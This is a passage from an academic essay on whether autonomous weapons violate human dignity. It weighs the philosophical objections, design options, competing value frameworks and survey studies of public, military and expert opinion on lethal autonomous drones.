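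The fourth premise deserves more attention than it gets. The person who activates the weapon may know a good deal about who will die. Heyns accepted this, and required human deliberation somewhere in the decisions that lead to an attack, though not before every shot. The premise is true of a drone that searches a province for days for anyone who looks like a fighter, but doubtful for one that a commander sends for ten minutes against a trench he has watched all morning.

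### Objections and replies

Critics ask why autonomous weapons are worse than others. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, a post on the ICRC's blog, Pop (2018) argued that if dignity comes from our ability to make our own choices, any weapon that kills people offends against it. If dignity is a high rank, being killed by something of lower rank might be an insult, but then so would being killed by a virus. Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons are not unique, since chemical and nuclear weapons also offend against dignity through the suffering they cause. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) places military AI in a long line of inventions, from artillery to precision missiles, that moved attackers further from their victims, and concludes that it does not change the moral structure of war.

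An opponent of autonomous weapons can answer that a rifle does not choose its target. This distinguishes autonomous weapons from rifles, but not from every other weapon. A gunner who shells a map square has not considered the individuals in it either. Nobody has considered the person who steps on a landmine, and on the usual definition a landmine is an autonomous weapon. Kahn (2022) argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that opponents have not agreed on a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapon has, and that is always incompatible with dignity. An opponent could stop looking for such a property and, to be consistent, also condemn landmines and blind shelling because nobody considers the individuals they harm.

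Birnbacher doubts that being killed by a machine is in itself demeaning. But he thinks autonomous weapons threaten the dignity of civilians, because they are unpredictable and usually only one side has them, which can cause dread severe enough to resemble torture. As Sharkey points out, remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. Birnbacher excludes soldiers from this argument because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out, but this reasoning hardly applies to conscripts.

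A blunter version of the objection is that the victim is dead either way. Rosert and Sauer answer that people have a right to be recognised as human in death. They add that a society whose soldiers no longer carry the burden of killing may lose touch with humanitarian norms. Haiden compares killing by machine to desecrating a corpse, which most people think wrongs the dead although they feel nothing. The comparison shows that someone can be wronged without experiencing it, but not that killing by machine is such a wrong. Rosert and Sauer's point about society may well be right, but it concerns the attackers, not the victim.

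Haiden replies to the appeal to humanity that engineers could build a machine that stops attacking when people throw down their arms. Surrendering to it might even be safer than surrendering to soldiers, some of whom abuse or murder their prisoners. This is a good answer about surrender, but it does not cover the bomber Stigler spared, whose crew had not surrendered and could lawfully have been killed. A programmer could add a rule to spare crippled aircraft, but then the programmer would be granting mercy in advance to a category. The discretion that lets a soldier spare an enemy out of pity also lets him pick a lawful target out of hatred. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller has argued that critics compare machines with an idealised human soldier.

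The objection that autonomous weapons reduce their targets to data can also apply when people choose the targets. An analyst who recommends a strike based on phone records and drone footage knows the target only as data, and so does the officer who approves it. Anyone who thinks this violates dignity should object to choosing targets this way even when a person fires the weapon.

Haiden thinks the most promising idea is that using a machine to kill expresses disrespect. He imagines a newspaper that sends a critic with no appreciation of music to review a piano concert. She does her job earnestly, but the pianist can still feel slighted. But what an act expresses depends on convention, and conventions change, so Haiden thinks people must first settle which acts express respect for conscious beings. *Lethal autonomous weapons systems, revulsion, and respect* (2022) argues that armies can respect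 the public's current attitudes without a comprehensive ban.

### Whether dignity should come first

Rosert and Sauer want campaigners to emphasize dignity over the danger to civilians, partly for tactical reasons. If the case for a ban rests on machines' inability to tell soldiers from civilians, better technology could invalidate it. States could also accept the argument and still permit the weapons wherever civilians are unlikely to be, such as on the high seas.

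Sharkey agrees that autonomous weapons compromise dignity but would not base the case against them on dignity alone. She is more convinced by the claim that machines lack the understanding that distinction and proportionality require, and she sees no good reason to expect them to acquire it. Rosert and Sauer also think such progress unlikely, but they do not want a ban to depend on that prediction. Their caution seems wise, given how much machine perception has improved since 2019.

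Critics also say that dignity is too vague. Pop would drop the word from the debate until people agree on what it means, and Rueda and colleagues point out that writers have used it both for and against robots that care for the elderly. It can also be used on both sides of the debate about weapons. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics* (2024) asks whether a precise weapon that kills instantly might be an improvement in terms of dignity. Rosert and Sauer reply that proportionality and "civilian" are vague too, and lawyers use them every day. This reply is only partly convincing, because lawyers argue about proportionality in borderline cases but agree that destroying a full hospital to kill one sentry would violate it, while people in the dignity debate disagree even about the central case of killing by an autonomous weapon.

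The dignity argument is hardest to defend when an autonomous weapon would save lives. Suppose that soldiers attacking a town would kill fifteen civilians and an autonomous weapon would kill five. Insisting on soldiers would mean accepting ten more deaths so that humans make the decisions. Heyns replied that the right to life protects a dignified life, not just survival, so it is not enough to count lives and ignore dignity. The ten civilians would probably not find this persuasive. Kahn proposes a middle course he calls "Restrictionism", under which concern for dignity limits the use of autonomous weapons but does not forbid it.

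### What a designer could do

When AI researchers threatened to boycott the South Korean university KAIST over a weapons laboratory, its president promised that the university would do no research "counter to human dignity", including research on autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Sharkey observes that nobody could tell from this which other projects he had ruled out. Designers face the same difficulty. *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) found that nobody had yet worked out how to apply dignity in assessing the risks of AI. A designer's options depend on which meaning of dignity she starts from.

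If inherent worth is read strictly, as requiring someone to judge each victim's case, a weapon may never select a person as its target. Designers can meet this requirement by limiting the list of target types to objects such as missiles and radars, and by making the weapon abort its attack if it detects a person nearby. An inspector could test both features with dummies on a firing range. Crewed vehicles are harder, because a weapon that attacks tanks kills the people inside, who have the same dignity as anyone else. On the strict reading, the list would have to exclude everything with a crew.

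Better sensors help such a weapon avoid people, but they can never entitle it to choose among them. Conroy distinguishes the "inadequate machine", which knows too little to be accurate, from the "missing human", who has no role in the decision. Better sensors address only the first problem. A weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier would still not understand the value of a life, and still no human being would have judged that the soldier it killed had to die, so all four premises would remain as true as before. Patrick Lin argued more generally in Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) that if these weapons are an assault on human rights, better science and engineering alone cannot solve the problem. On Haiden's reading, only a conscious machine would change the third premise. No engineer knows how to specify one, and Heyns thought that machines were by nature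 incapable of understanding what it means to take a life.

**Heyns's reading of inherent worth.** Heyns asked for human deliberation in each attack, which is a looser requirement. The weapon could stay locked until a commander entered a target description, an area and a time limit for that attack, and shut down when the time ran out. The designer still has to decide what counts as one attack. Sending fifty drones against a column of trucks may be one attack or fifty. Heyns allowed one deliberation to cover several shots, but the longer and wider the attack, the less the commander can know about the people it will kill.

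**The dignity of the person who kills.** Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, objects to delegating complex value judgements to machines. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, concludes that a human being must always be able to approve or reject a targeting decision, whoever or whatever selected the target, because moral agency cannot survive otherwise. A designer could make the weapon hold fire until an operator approves each target, show her the target and its surroundings, and prevent her from approving a whole list at once. The weapon would no longer be autonomous in the usual sense, and an enemy could stop it by jamming the radio link. Whatever the interface, the operator would also have no real choice if her commander punished her for refusing.

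Many weapons will probably have a switch between remote control and autonomous operation. Baker's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018) points out that outsiders could then not tell, after a killing, whether the weapon had violated the victim's dignity, since the dignity objection applies only to autonomous operation. A tamper-proof log of the switch's position would show them which mode was in use, unless the army classified the log.

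If dignity is a status that grounds rights, the designer must look to those rights. The weapon must accept surrender. It must also spare soldiers who are too badly wounded to fight, or leave the decision to someone who can recognise them. Outside armed conflict the requirements are stricter, because human rights law allows police to kill only in exceptional cases such as self-defence. A border gun that fires at everyone who crosses a line could not comply. These requirements are useful, but a designer could derive nearly all of them from existing law without mentioning dignity.

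If dignity is a right not to be humiliated, the harm to prevent is dread and degradation. Designers can try to reduce it by limiting how long a weapon circles over a village, making its behaviour predictable to the people below and avoiding munitions that burn their victims. Researchers could interview residents to find out whether these measures worked. But the same measures would suit piloted drones equally well, and a silent weapon that killed without warning might satisfy them without addressing the main complaint.

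Some versions of the dignity objection cannot be translated into design requirements. Ulgen (2016), in *Human Dignity in an Age of Autonomous Weapons*, puts the objection to riskless war in Kantian terms, arguing that such war denies the equality of persons. No designer would endanger her own side's soldiers to even out the risk. If people regard sending a machine to kill someone as contempt, designing the machine better would not change what the act expresses, and the remedy is for governments to agree not to use machines this way.

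## Choosing a value framework and testing whether it is universal

A team that wants to design a weapon around shared human values needs a list of them, and the available lists are surprisingly different. The best-known psychological survey of values does not include life or dignity as items, while the best-known list for computer systems includes courtesy and calmness. The team's choice of list will shape all its later work. Calling the list universal does not justify that choice unless the team explains in what sense it is universal.

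### Where lists of values come from

Moral theory is the only source that offers arguments for why each value matters. Utilitarians derive all other values from welfare, and Kantians start from respect for persons. The drawback is abstraction. Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018), in *Why value sensitive design needs ethical commitments*, repeat the common complaint that the principles of classical theories are too indeterminate to show which specific acts to perform.

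Human rights and the law of war are more specific, and governments have already accepted them. The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 by 48 votes to none, with eight abstentions, and every state has joined the Geneva Conventions of 1949. The French philosopher Jacques Maritain recounted that people with violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, on condition that nobody asked for their reasons.

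In 1947 the American Anthropological Association's board warned that a declaration of human rights might express only the values of Western Europe and America. Most of Africa was still under colonial rule and had no vote on it. The objection that the rights are not universal is weaker now, because every UN member has since ratified at least one of the main human rights treaties. A more practical drawback of using law as the framework is that it contains only the minimum that states would agree to, and they have not agreed on whether a machine may choose whom to kill.

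The list that Friedman and Kahn developed for information systems has thirteen values. Some, such as welfare and accountability, would fit almost any technology, while others, such as informed consent and universal usability, come from work on software. The list's advantage is that designers have practice in turning its values into features, but it suits products whose users are the main people affected. Weapons are used on targets without their informed consent, and universal usability is undesirable in a rifle because it would allow a child to fire it.

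In medicine, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress proposed four principles in 1979: respect for autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm, and justice. People of different faiths can accept them without agreeing on an ethical theory, and hospital ethics committees have applied them for decades. But doctors and patients normally both want what is good for the patient, whereas a weapon is meant to harm the person it is used on. The principle of avoiding harm therefore either rules out all weapons or needs exceptions not found in medical ethics.

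Professional codes, such as the Pentagon's five principles, are written for the people who have to follow them. In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt argue that armed forces should borrow from the codes for civilian technologies such as commercial drones and self-driving cars, because civilian and military developers use the same methods and run the same risks, including biased data and fatal misrecognition. This is convincing for reliability and bias, but a military code also needs rules on whom a weapon may deliberately kill, which a code for self-driving cars does not have to include.

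Companies can also rewrite their codes. In 2018, after staff protested against its work on a Pentagon drone project, Google published principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. Galliott and colleagues found the document ambiguous, because Google was openly eager for new Pentagon contracts. Google dropped the pledge in February 2025.

### What "universal" can mean

People who call a value universal may mean that everyone holds it, that everyone gives it the same priority, or that everyone has reason to accept it.

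Whether everyone holds a value is a factual question that surveys and anthropological fieldwork can help answer. A single person indifferent to the value would refute the literal claim that everyone holds it, so defenders of the claim usually mean that the value is found in every society.

Whether everyone ranks the value alike is also a question of fact, but it is much harder to answer. Two governments may both care about foreign civilians and their own troops, yet disagree about how many soldiers they would risk to spare one civilian. To compare their rankings, a researcher has to find out how much of one value each government would give up for the other.

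The claim that everyone has reason to accept a value is a moral claim, and it can be true even if many people reject that value. For much of history, people in many societies accepted slavery. If moral claims needed universal agreement to be true, abolitionists would have been mistaken to call slavery wrong while others still accepted it.

Only an argument can establish the moral claim. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, for example, asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle, given how it would affect each person. The case for valuing life is simpler, since people need to be alive to pursue nearly anything else they care about. That gives each person a reason to value her own life, but only a further argument can show that she has reason to value a stranger's. Relativists such as Gilbert Harman doubt that any argument can give reasons to someone who does not already care.

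Facts about what people value still have some bearing on the moral claim. If well-informed people keep disagreeing after hearing each other's arguments, both sides should be less confident. Agreement between peoples who have had little contact is hard to explain as local habit, although they may share a bias.

### What Schwartz found

In 1992, the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out the most widely used theory of what people value. He defined values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He reasoned that people everywhere have biological needs, must coordinate with others and depend on the survival of their groups. He derived ten basic values from these requirements: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence here means concern for people one is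 close to, and universalism means concern for all people and for nature.

Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. Neighboring values are usually easy to pursue together, while those on opposite sides tend to conflict. For example, benevolence and universalism lie opposite achievement and power because it is hard to serve others while seeking to dominate them.

To test the theory, Schwartz asked people to rate 56 items, such as social justice and national security, as guiding principles in their lives, from −1 (opposed to their values) to 7 (of supreme importance). He then mapped the items so that those with similar patterns of ratings lay close together. In most countries, the items fell into roughly the regions the theory predicted. This suggests that people in many cultures understand the values in similar ways and feel similar tensions between them, but it does not mean they rank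 the values alike.

In 2001 Schwartz and Anat Bardi compared how people ranked values in representative or nearly representative samples from 13 countries, and among schoolteachers from 56 countries and students from 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked as most important, and power, tradition and stimulation as least important. In 83 per cent of the samples, the ranking correlated with the common order at 0.8 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. In 2011 Ronald Fischer and Schwartz found that, for most values, country explained only a small part of the differences in how important people considered them.

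This agreement is impressive, but it is between averages. Two countries can have the same average ranking even if many individuals in each reject it. Teachers and students may also resemble their counterparts abroad more than farmers at home. And people can rate social justice highly on a questionnaire without having to give anything up for it.

The results are even less informative about weapons. Of the three values most often cited in the debate, only justice is among the 56 items. Benevolence and universalism, the two values that concern other people's welfare, both rank near the top. They rarely conflict in peacetime but often do in war, because a soldier who protects her comrades may have to endanger strangers. Schwartz's data show that people care about both groups, but not how much danger to strangers they would accept to keep a comrade safe.

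Anthropological evidence also suggests that societies share some values, but not all of these values favour restraint. In 2019 Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, and nearly every judgement they found was favourable. Two of the seven were helping one's group and being brave, which people can do while attacking their neighbours.

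Finding the same ranking of values in every country would not show that the ranking is right. If power had come first everywhere, it would not follow that armies should seek power above all else. Schwartz and Bardi explain the common order by how it helps societies function. That may be why people hold these values, but it does not justify them.

### Evidence of disagreement

A 2021 study in the journal *Information* examined states' submissions to the Geneva experts and research on military cultures. It argued that engineers in two countries may share an abstract value but make different design decisions, because they interpret it through different norms. Even close allies like Australia, Britain and the United States differ in how they train soldiers to think about force and in what the law requires before they adopt a new weapon. One state could declare its weapon "accountable" by a standard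 that another would reject.

The study also cited countries' disagreement over a ban. Human Rights Watch counted 30 supporters among the 97 countries that had commented by August 2020. China was one of the 30, but its definition excluded any system that a human supervisor could still shut down, so its ban would not have covered most of the weapons then planned.

These are government positions, which may reflect interests as well as values, and most of the 30 were not known to be developing such weapons. The study took the lack of an agreed definition as a sign that a shared set of values was unlikely. States have since agreed on a wording but remain divided over a treaty, so agreement on definitions seems a poor guide to agreement on values.

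More recent evidence comes from five regional consultations on military AI in 2025. Spain, South Korea and the Netherlands convened them in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) ran the sessions. *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance*, Afina's report for UNIDIR, found that officials from every region made compliance with international law a priority.

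States disagreed about what "responsible" military AI means. Several, particularly in Latin America and the Caribbean, objected to counting greater lethality as an opportunity of AI, because they thought it incompatible with responsibility. Some other states argued that modern warfare makes it responsible to adopt AI, as long as they stay within the law.

Priorities also varied with local threats. African states worried most about armed groups acquiring the technology, while several in West Asia and the Middle East were more concerned about AI and nuclear weapons. Some Latin American participants observed that their region has no wars between states. These differences may reflect circumstances more than values, since a government might well change its mind about lethality if its region became more dangerous.

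In one exercise during the consultations, participants played officials with two months to buy three AI systems during an escalating conflict. The systems were electronic warfare equipment, a reconnaissance swarm, and software to support commanders' decisions, including decisions to use force. For each system, every participant voted for three of ten safeguards. The table shows the percentage of each region's votes that went to each of four safeguards for the decision-support software.

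| Safeguard | Africa | Asia-Pacific | Europe and North America | Latin America and the Caribbean | West Asia and the Middle East |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular legal reviews | 17.1 | 17.9 | 16.1 | 18.5 | 17.6 |
| Review by an independent third party | 2.3 | 1.1 | 16.1 | 11.1 | 4.4 |
| Buyer takes over all maintenance | 14.7 | 4.2 | 3.2 | 0 | 14.7 |
| Supplier discloses new vulnerabilities | 6.2 | 20.0 | 3.2 | 14.8 | 13.2 |

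This was the only system for which support for legal reviews was almost identical across regions. For the electronic warfare equipment, support ranged from 3 per cent in West Asia and the Middle East to 23.3 per cent in Europe and North America.

The other differences look large but are based on very few voters. The percentages imply that about ten people voted in the European and North American group, and that its 16.1 per cent for third-party review amounts to five votes. Afina cautions that the results do not represent regional positions. Participants also voted on terms of purchase rather than values, and a country that depends on foreign suppliers has practical reasons to want control of maintenance whatever its values. None of the three systems was an autonomous weapon.

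The evidence therefore supports the claim that people in most societies hold some of the same abstract values. There is some evidence for a common ranking of Schwartz's ten values, but almost none for a common ranking of the values at stake in weapons design.

### The problem of moral commitment

Even if everyone ranked the values alike, a design team would still have to ask whether the ranking was right. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits argued in 2010 that value sensitive design cannot answer this, because it offers no way to tell moral values from the preferences and whims of the people consulted. Suppose operators ask for fewer warning messages and villagers ask never to hear a drone overhead. A team can record both requests, but recording them does not settle whether either is a moral claim or which should prevail.

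Jacobs and Huldtgren take the objection further, arguing that designers who rely on surveys of universal values for direction risk committing the naturalistic fallacy by inferring what people should value from what they do value. This inference would fail even if the surveys were perfectly accurate. They also agree with Alan Borning and Michael Muller that researchers often leave their own values unstated and so claim more impartiality than they have.

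As a remedy, they propose that designers name an ethical theory at the start and keep to it. They recommend a "mid-level" theory, which is a set of principles that are each binding unless they conflict with an equal or stronger obligation. Classical theories are too abstract, and reasoning only by comparison with past cases tends to hide the principle that makes two cases alike. The theory should also be simple enough for engineers to use without training in ethics. Both the four principles of medical ethics and the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges arrangements by what people are actually able to do and be, would qualify.

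Jacobs has since built the capability approach into a method called capability sensitive design, the subject of *Bridging the Theory-Practice Gap*. The method would have some appeal for weapons design, because Nussbaum's list of central capabilities begins with life and includes being treated as a dignified being of equal worth. But killing someone removes all her capabilities at once, and the list includes no criteria for when a soldier may kill.

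The case for mid-level theories rests partly on the claim that rival moral theories now agree in practice. Jacobs and Huldtgren's example is that utilitarians and Kantians both accept respect for autonomy in medical research. Autonomous weapons are a counterexample. If such a weapon would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would, a utilitarian has a strong reason to use it, while a Kantian may think it wrong to let any machine choose whom to kill. Mid-level principles would not remove this disagreement, because utilitarians and Kantians would give "respect for persons" different weight.

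Jacobs and Huldtgren also let designers choose the theory, so a manufacturer could pick one that justifies its product. It would at least have to state its choice, which a reviewer could then challenge.

Defenders of value sensitive design can answer the charge that the method has no moral commitments. In their 2019 book on it, Friedman and David Hendry treat justice as an objective value that belongs in every project, whatever the stakeholders say. This still leaves open what justice requires of a weapon.

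A better reply is that consulting people involves no fallacy if designers treat people's judgements as evidence rather than proof. Beauchamp and Childress also start from considered moral judgements. John Rawls described how to revise such judgements and one's principles in light of each other until they fit. Judgements that depend on ignorance or self-interest can be discarded in the process. This suggests a rough test for separating values from preferences. A demand reflects a value if the person making it would still make it when facing the weapon herself. The operators' wish for fewer warnings fails this test unless fewer warnings also mean fewer mistakes.

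So the objection holds against a team that assumes survey results settle what is right, but not against one that states its moral starting point and lets stakeholders challenge it. For a weapon, the most defensible starting point is the law of war and human rights, because the governments that buy weapons have already accepted both. A team that wants to go beyond the law should say which moral theory it relies on.

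### The argument from public conscience

Some opponents of autonomous weapons think the law already gives public opinion moral authority, because the Martens clause appeals to "the dictates of public conscience". Polls have found majorities against autonomous weapons in many countries, and religious leaders, scientists and technology workers have spoken out against them. These opponents conclude that the weapons violate the clause.

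The legal support for this is limited. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of addressing rapid changes in military technology. Yet the court could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The clause is therefore unlikely to settle whether using a sentry gun is lawful.

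The argument also depends on whose conscience counts. The original clause of 1899 referred to usages among "civilized nations", a term that then excluded most of the world's people. The modern text has dropped that phrase, but anyone measuring public conscience must still decide whom to ask. Seth Baum argued similarly in 2020 that programming machines to follow society's ethical views requires someone to choose whose views to include, how to identify them and how to combine them, and that each choice is a moral one.

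A bigger problem is that opinion is not the same as conscience. In August 1945 a Gallup poll found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of using the atomic bomb on Japanese cities. Few people who cite polls against autonomous weapons would accept that this approval made the bombing right. Opponents who rely on polls also risk losing their argument if the public gets used to autonomous weapons.

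They have a partial answer, because the clause can only add protection. A poll in favour of a weapon could not make it lawful if a treaty forbids it, but widespread revulsion might be a reason to restrict a weapon that no treaty mentions. This makes sense as a legal precaution, since giving up a weapon needlessly is usually a less serious mistake than killing people wrongly. But this precautionary argument doesn't show that the public has any special insight into what is right, and it fails if the weapon would have saved lives.

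Public conscience would carry more moral weight if it meant what informed people in many countries still believed after hearing the best arguments against their view. Such agreement would be real evidence, though not proof, that everyone has reason to accept a restriction. A quick poll falls well short of this. It is a reasonable basis for demanding that governments justify their weapons to the public, but a designer cannot derive a requirement from it.

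## Asking people which values matter most

A design team that has a list of values still has to learn how people rank them, because no weapon can serve them all equally well. Finding out which values people hold and how they rank them is called value elicitation. Schwartz's surveys are little help here because his questionnaire omits life and dignity. Over the past dozen years, researchers have instead asked members of the public, soldiers and weapons experts directly about autonomous weapons. Their answers vary widely, partly because researchers asked different people in different ways.

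| Method | What participants do | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | Say how far they agree with a statement, or how important something is | How groups differ when they answer the same question | What people would give up, since they can rate everything as important |
| Survey experiment | React to one of several versions of a story, assigned at random | Which detail changes people's minds | The weight of any value the story does not put at stake |
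| Deliberation | Discuss the values with others, sometimes ranking options before and after | People's reasons, and values the researchers forgot | What a whole population thinks, since the groups are small |
| Choice under a budget | Buy design features with too little money for all of them | Which features people sacrifice for others | Why they chose, unless they explain it, or whether they want the weapon at all |

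### Polls and rating scales

The earliest evidence comes from opinion polls. When the political scientist Charli Carpenter asked Americans about autonomous weapons in 2013, about 55 per cent opposed them. In a 2015 online poll by the Open Roboethics Institute, 67 per cent of respondents supported a ban, most often because they thought only humans should decide to end a life. In later Ipsos polls, which campaigners against the weapons paid for, about 61 per cent of respondents worldwide were opposed.

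Galliott and Wyatt (2020), in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that Carpenter's questions were leading and emotive, and that wording strongly affects answers on this subject. They cite a 2016 study by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, in which opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48 to 27 per cent if the weapons protected American soldiers and worked better than remote-controlled ones.

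Designers learn more from people's reasons than from the level of opposition. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, cite a 2020 Ipsos poll in which 66 per cent of opponents of autonomous weapons agreed that letting machines decide to kill would cross a moral line. Fifty-three per cent agreed that the weapons would be unaccountable, and 42 per cent worried about technical failures. Respondents could choose several reasons and didn't have to trade one against another, so the percentages don't establish that they value something close to dignity most and reliability least. In these polls Ipsos asked only opponents for their reasons, so the results don't show what supporters value.

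In 2019, Galliott and Wyatt used rating scales to survey more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. The trainees' views matter because, as Galliott, Baggiarini and Rupka (2025) observe, their generation will be the first to deploy autonomous systems systematically.

The trainees said how willing they would be to go into combat alongside robots at four levels of independence. The vast majority accepted a robot that a human operator fully controlled. A slim majority, 51.7 per cent, accepted one that could use force within a predefined area according to preprogrammed rules. Roughly 47 per cent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a fully autonomous weapon (41.9 per cent of navy trainees, 48.2 per cent of army trainees and 50 per cent of air force trainees), and the rest were willing or unsure. These figures do not quite support Galliott and Wyatt's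 conclusion that a significant majority would refuse.

The trainees also rated how much the benefits and risks influenced their willingness. Between 83 and 89 per cent considered a possible reduction in harm to civilians, allies and their own forces important, while fewer than 12 per cent considered a reduction in harm to enemy combatants important. Among the risks, 86 per cent considered inaccurate targeting important, 75.5 per cent the loss of human control, and 59.4 per cent accountability problems.

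The result about enemies matters to the dignity debate because the person whose dignity is at stake is often an enemy soldier. The low rating may mean only that the trainees didn't see sparing enemy lives as a reason to want a robot in the team, not that they thought those lives worthless. Even so, Galliott and Wyatt call it a warning sign and recommend more ethics training. They evidently don't think a designer should simply adopt the trainees' ranking, and they are right, because an army must protect enemies who surrender whether or not its officers care about them.

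Most trainees rated all 13 risks as at least somewhat important. A scale lets people sincerely rate every risk as important, but that doesn't help an engineer who has to decide which safeguard to leave out.

### The convoy study

Dignity is hard to study with a poll because few people will say it is unimportant. In *Moral Values Related to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Verdiesen, Santoni de Sio and Dignum (2019) took an indirect approach, combining rating scales with an experiment. They described an attack and asked people whether it respected human dignity, varying only the type of drone used.

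In their story, a military convoy is taking supplies to a camp near Mosul, Iraq, with an armed drone overhead. The drone detects a vehicle approaching at high speed, carrying four people with large weapon-shaped objects, and identifies the driver as a known insurgent. It attacks and kills all four, along with five children who were playing near the road.

Some respondents read that the drone was human-operated, and others read only that it was autonomous. A third group read that it was autonomous, "independently deliberates between a series of options" and weighs the pros and cons before attacking. Respondents then rated nine statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree). One was about human dignity, and the others covered topics such as trust, blame and anxiety.

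The researchers ran the study twice. The first sample was 239 people at the Dutch defence ministry, 149 of them military, whom they reached by asking about 40 contacts to pass the survey on. The second was 294 civilians recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These are the average ratings for "The actions of the drone respect human dignity":

| Sample | Human-operated drone | Autonomous drone | Autonomous drone that "deliberates" |
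|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch defence staff | 36 | 28 | 24 |
| Online civilians | 29 | 31 | 31 |

The defence staff saw less respect for dignity when the drone was autonomous, and the least when it weighed its options. The civilians saw no difference. Readers of the abstract could easily miss this, because it reports that both groups thought autonomous weapons had less respect for the dignity of human life. The conclusion describes the effect only as "less apparent" among civilians.

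Both groups worried more about the autonomous drones than about the human-operated one. But the defence staff put more blame on the human-operated drone, while the civilians put more on the autonomous ones. This difference is hard to interpret because the statement they rated was "The drone is to blame for the action". Someone who held the pilot responsible might agree, taking "the drone" to include its crew, or disagree, because the aircraft itself did nothing wrong.

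Verdiesen and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their study. They had not tested whether their statements measured the intended values. Other researchers would find it hard to reproduce the way they chose the nine values, and in retrospect they thought anxiety should not have been one of them. Neither sample was representative, and both came from north-western Europe and the United States.

A more basic limitation is that the nine statements do not measure how much respondents care about each value. A respondent who gives the drone 24 for dignity thinks the attack showed little respect for dignity, but may consider it less important than the convoy's safety. All the dignity scores are low, perhaps because five children die in every version. The study is therefore evidence that people in one defence ministry associate autonomy with a loss of dignity, but not of how they would rank dignity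 among other values.

### A choice between two drones

In June 2022, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 American adults which drone a commander should use in a United Nations operation against the armed group Boko Haram in Nigeria. In the scenario, the commander wants to attack a suspected training camp in a village and can send either a remote-controlled or an autonomous drone. Either drone could mistake civilians for insurgents and kill them.

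The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups and gave them different information about the risk of such mistakes. In the control group, which received no information about the risk, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that the risk was the same for both drones doubled the odds that they would choose it, which implies support of around 13 per cent. When the remote-controlled drone was modestly more likely to hit the wrong people, the odds were about ten times higher than when the risks were equal, which implies support of around 60 per cent. Making the remote-controlled drone much more likely to hit the wrong people added no statistically significant support, so a sizeable minority still preferred a human pilot even when that meant more mistakes.

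The other two concerns had less influence. One group read that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would answer for any unlawful killing of civilians. Its members were no more likely to choose the autonomous drone than people who had read only that the risks were equal. In a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 per cent thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths caused by an autonomous drone, but this belief did not predict which drone they chose.

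To study dignity, the researchers surveyed 836 of the original participants again a month later. They asked whether even terrorists should be treated with dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution machine would be a worse violation of prisoners' dignity. People who scored higher on these questions were more likely to prefer the remote-controlled drone. This link follows partly from the questions themselves, because anyone who thinks only humans may kill humans has more or less already rejected the autonomous drone. The link weakened when the autonomous drone was less likely to kill civilians, and many people then set their concern about dignity aside.

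In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 per cent saw no difference in dignity between death by an autonomous drone and death by a remote-controlled one. Yet 41 per cent thought that being killed by a computer program was less ethical. Some participants in the main experiment wrote that killing should be done "by human hands", or that computers have no compassion, without mentioning dignity. Campaigners and philosophers would call these concerns about dignity. The public seems to share some of their intuition without calling it dignity, so survey questions that use only that word may undercount the people who hold it.

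This order of concerns is nearly the reverse of the one in the Ipsos poll, where the moral line came first and malfunctions last. The samples differ, but the method probably explains much of the gap. Ipsos let opponents endorse a principle without giving anything up, whereas Rosendorf and colleagues made people weigh it against civilian lives. That choice is closer to the one a designer faces, but it is still artificial, because participants were given error rates as established facts, which no army has for a new weapon, and they could not call off the strike.

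The experiment does not fully support either side of the dispute over whether campaigners should emphasise dignity. As Rosert and Sauer feared, American opinion shifted once the machine made fewer mistakes. But an appeal to dignity alone would persuade fewer people to begin with. Rosendorf and colleagues recommend combining the argument about dignity with the argument about mistakes.

### What discussion changes

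In a poll, people answer alone and usually right away. Two of the three researchers from the convoy study later tried value deliberation, a method that gives people more time. They invited 33 experts, of whom 14 took part in two online sessions and 12 gave usable answers. The participants included military personnel, policymakers, researchers and people from industry.

The experts read about a drone that protects soldiers while they clear a road of explosives. It detects movement behind a rock 300 metres away. They ranked five possible responses by the drone, with the further option of rejecting them all, then discussed the values involved and ranked the options again. Their first choice both times was a drone that only warned the soldiers. Their second was one that recognised weapons and asked permission to attack, and their third was one that recognised the people's faces with 99 per cent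 confidence and asked permission. They ranked the options in which the drone attacked by itself lower than these three.

After the discussion, the experts' combined ranking changed in only one way: automatic attack based on facial recognition moved from just below automatic attack based on recognising weapons to just above it. Most of the experts said they had not changed their ranking, or had not meant to. The researchers took the reversal as a sign that discussing values can change people's preferences unconsciously. That is possible, but with only 12 people, one or two changes of mind could reverse the order, and no comparison group ranked the options twice without a discussion in between.

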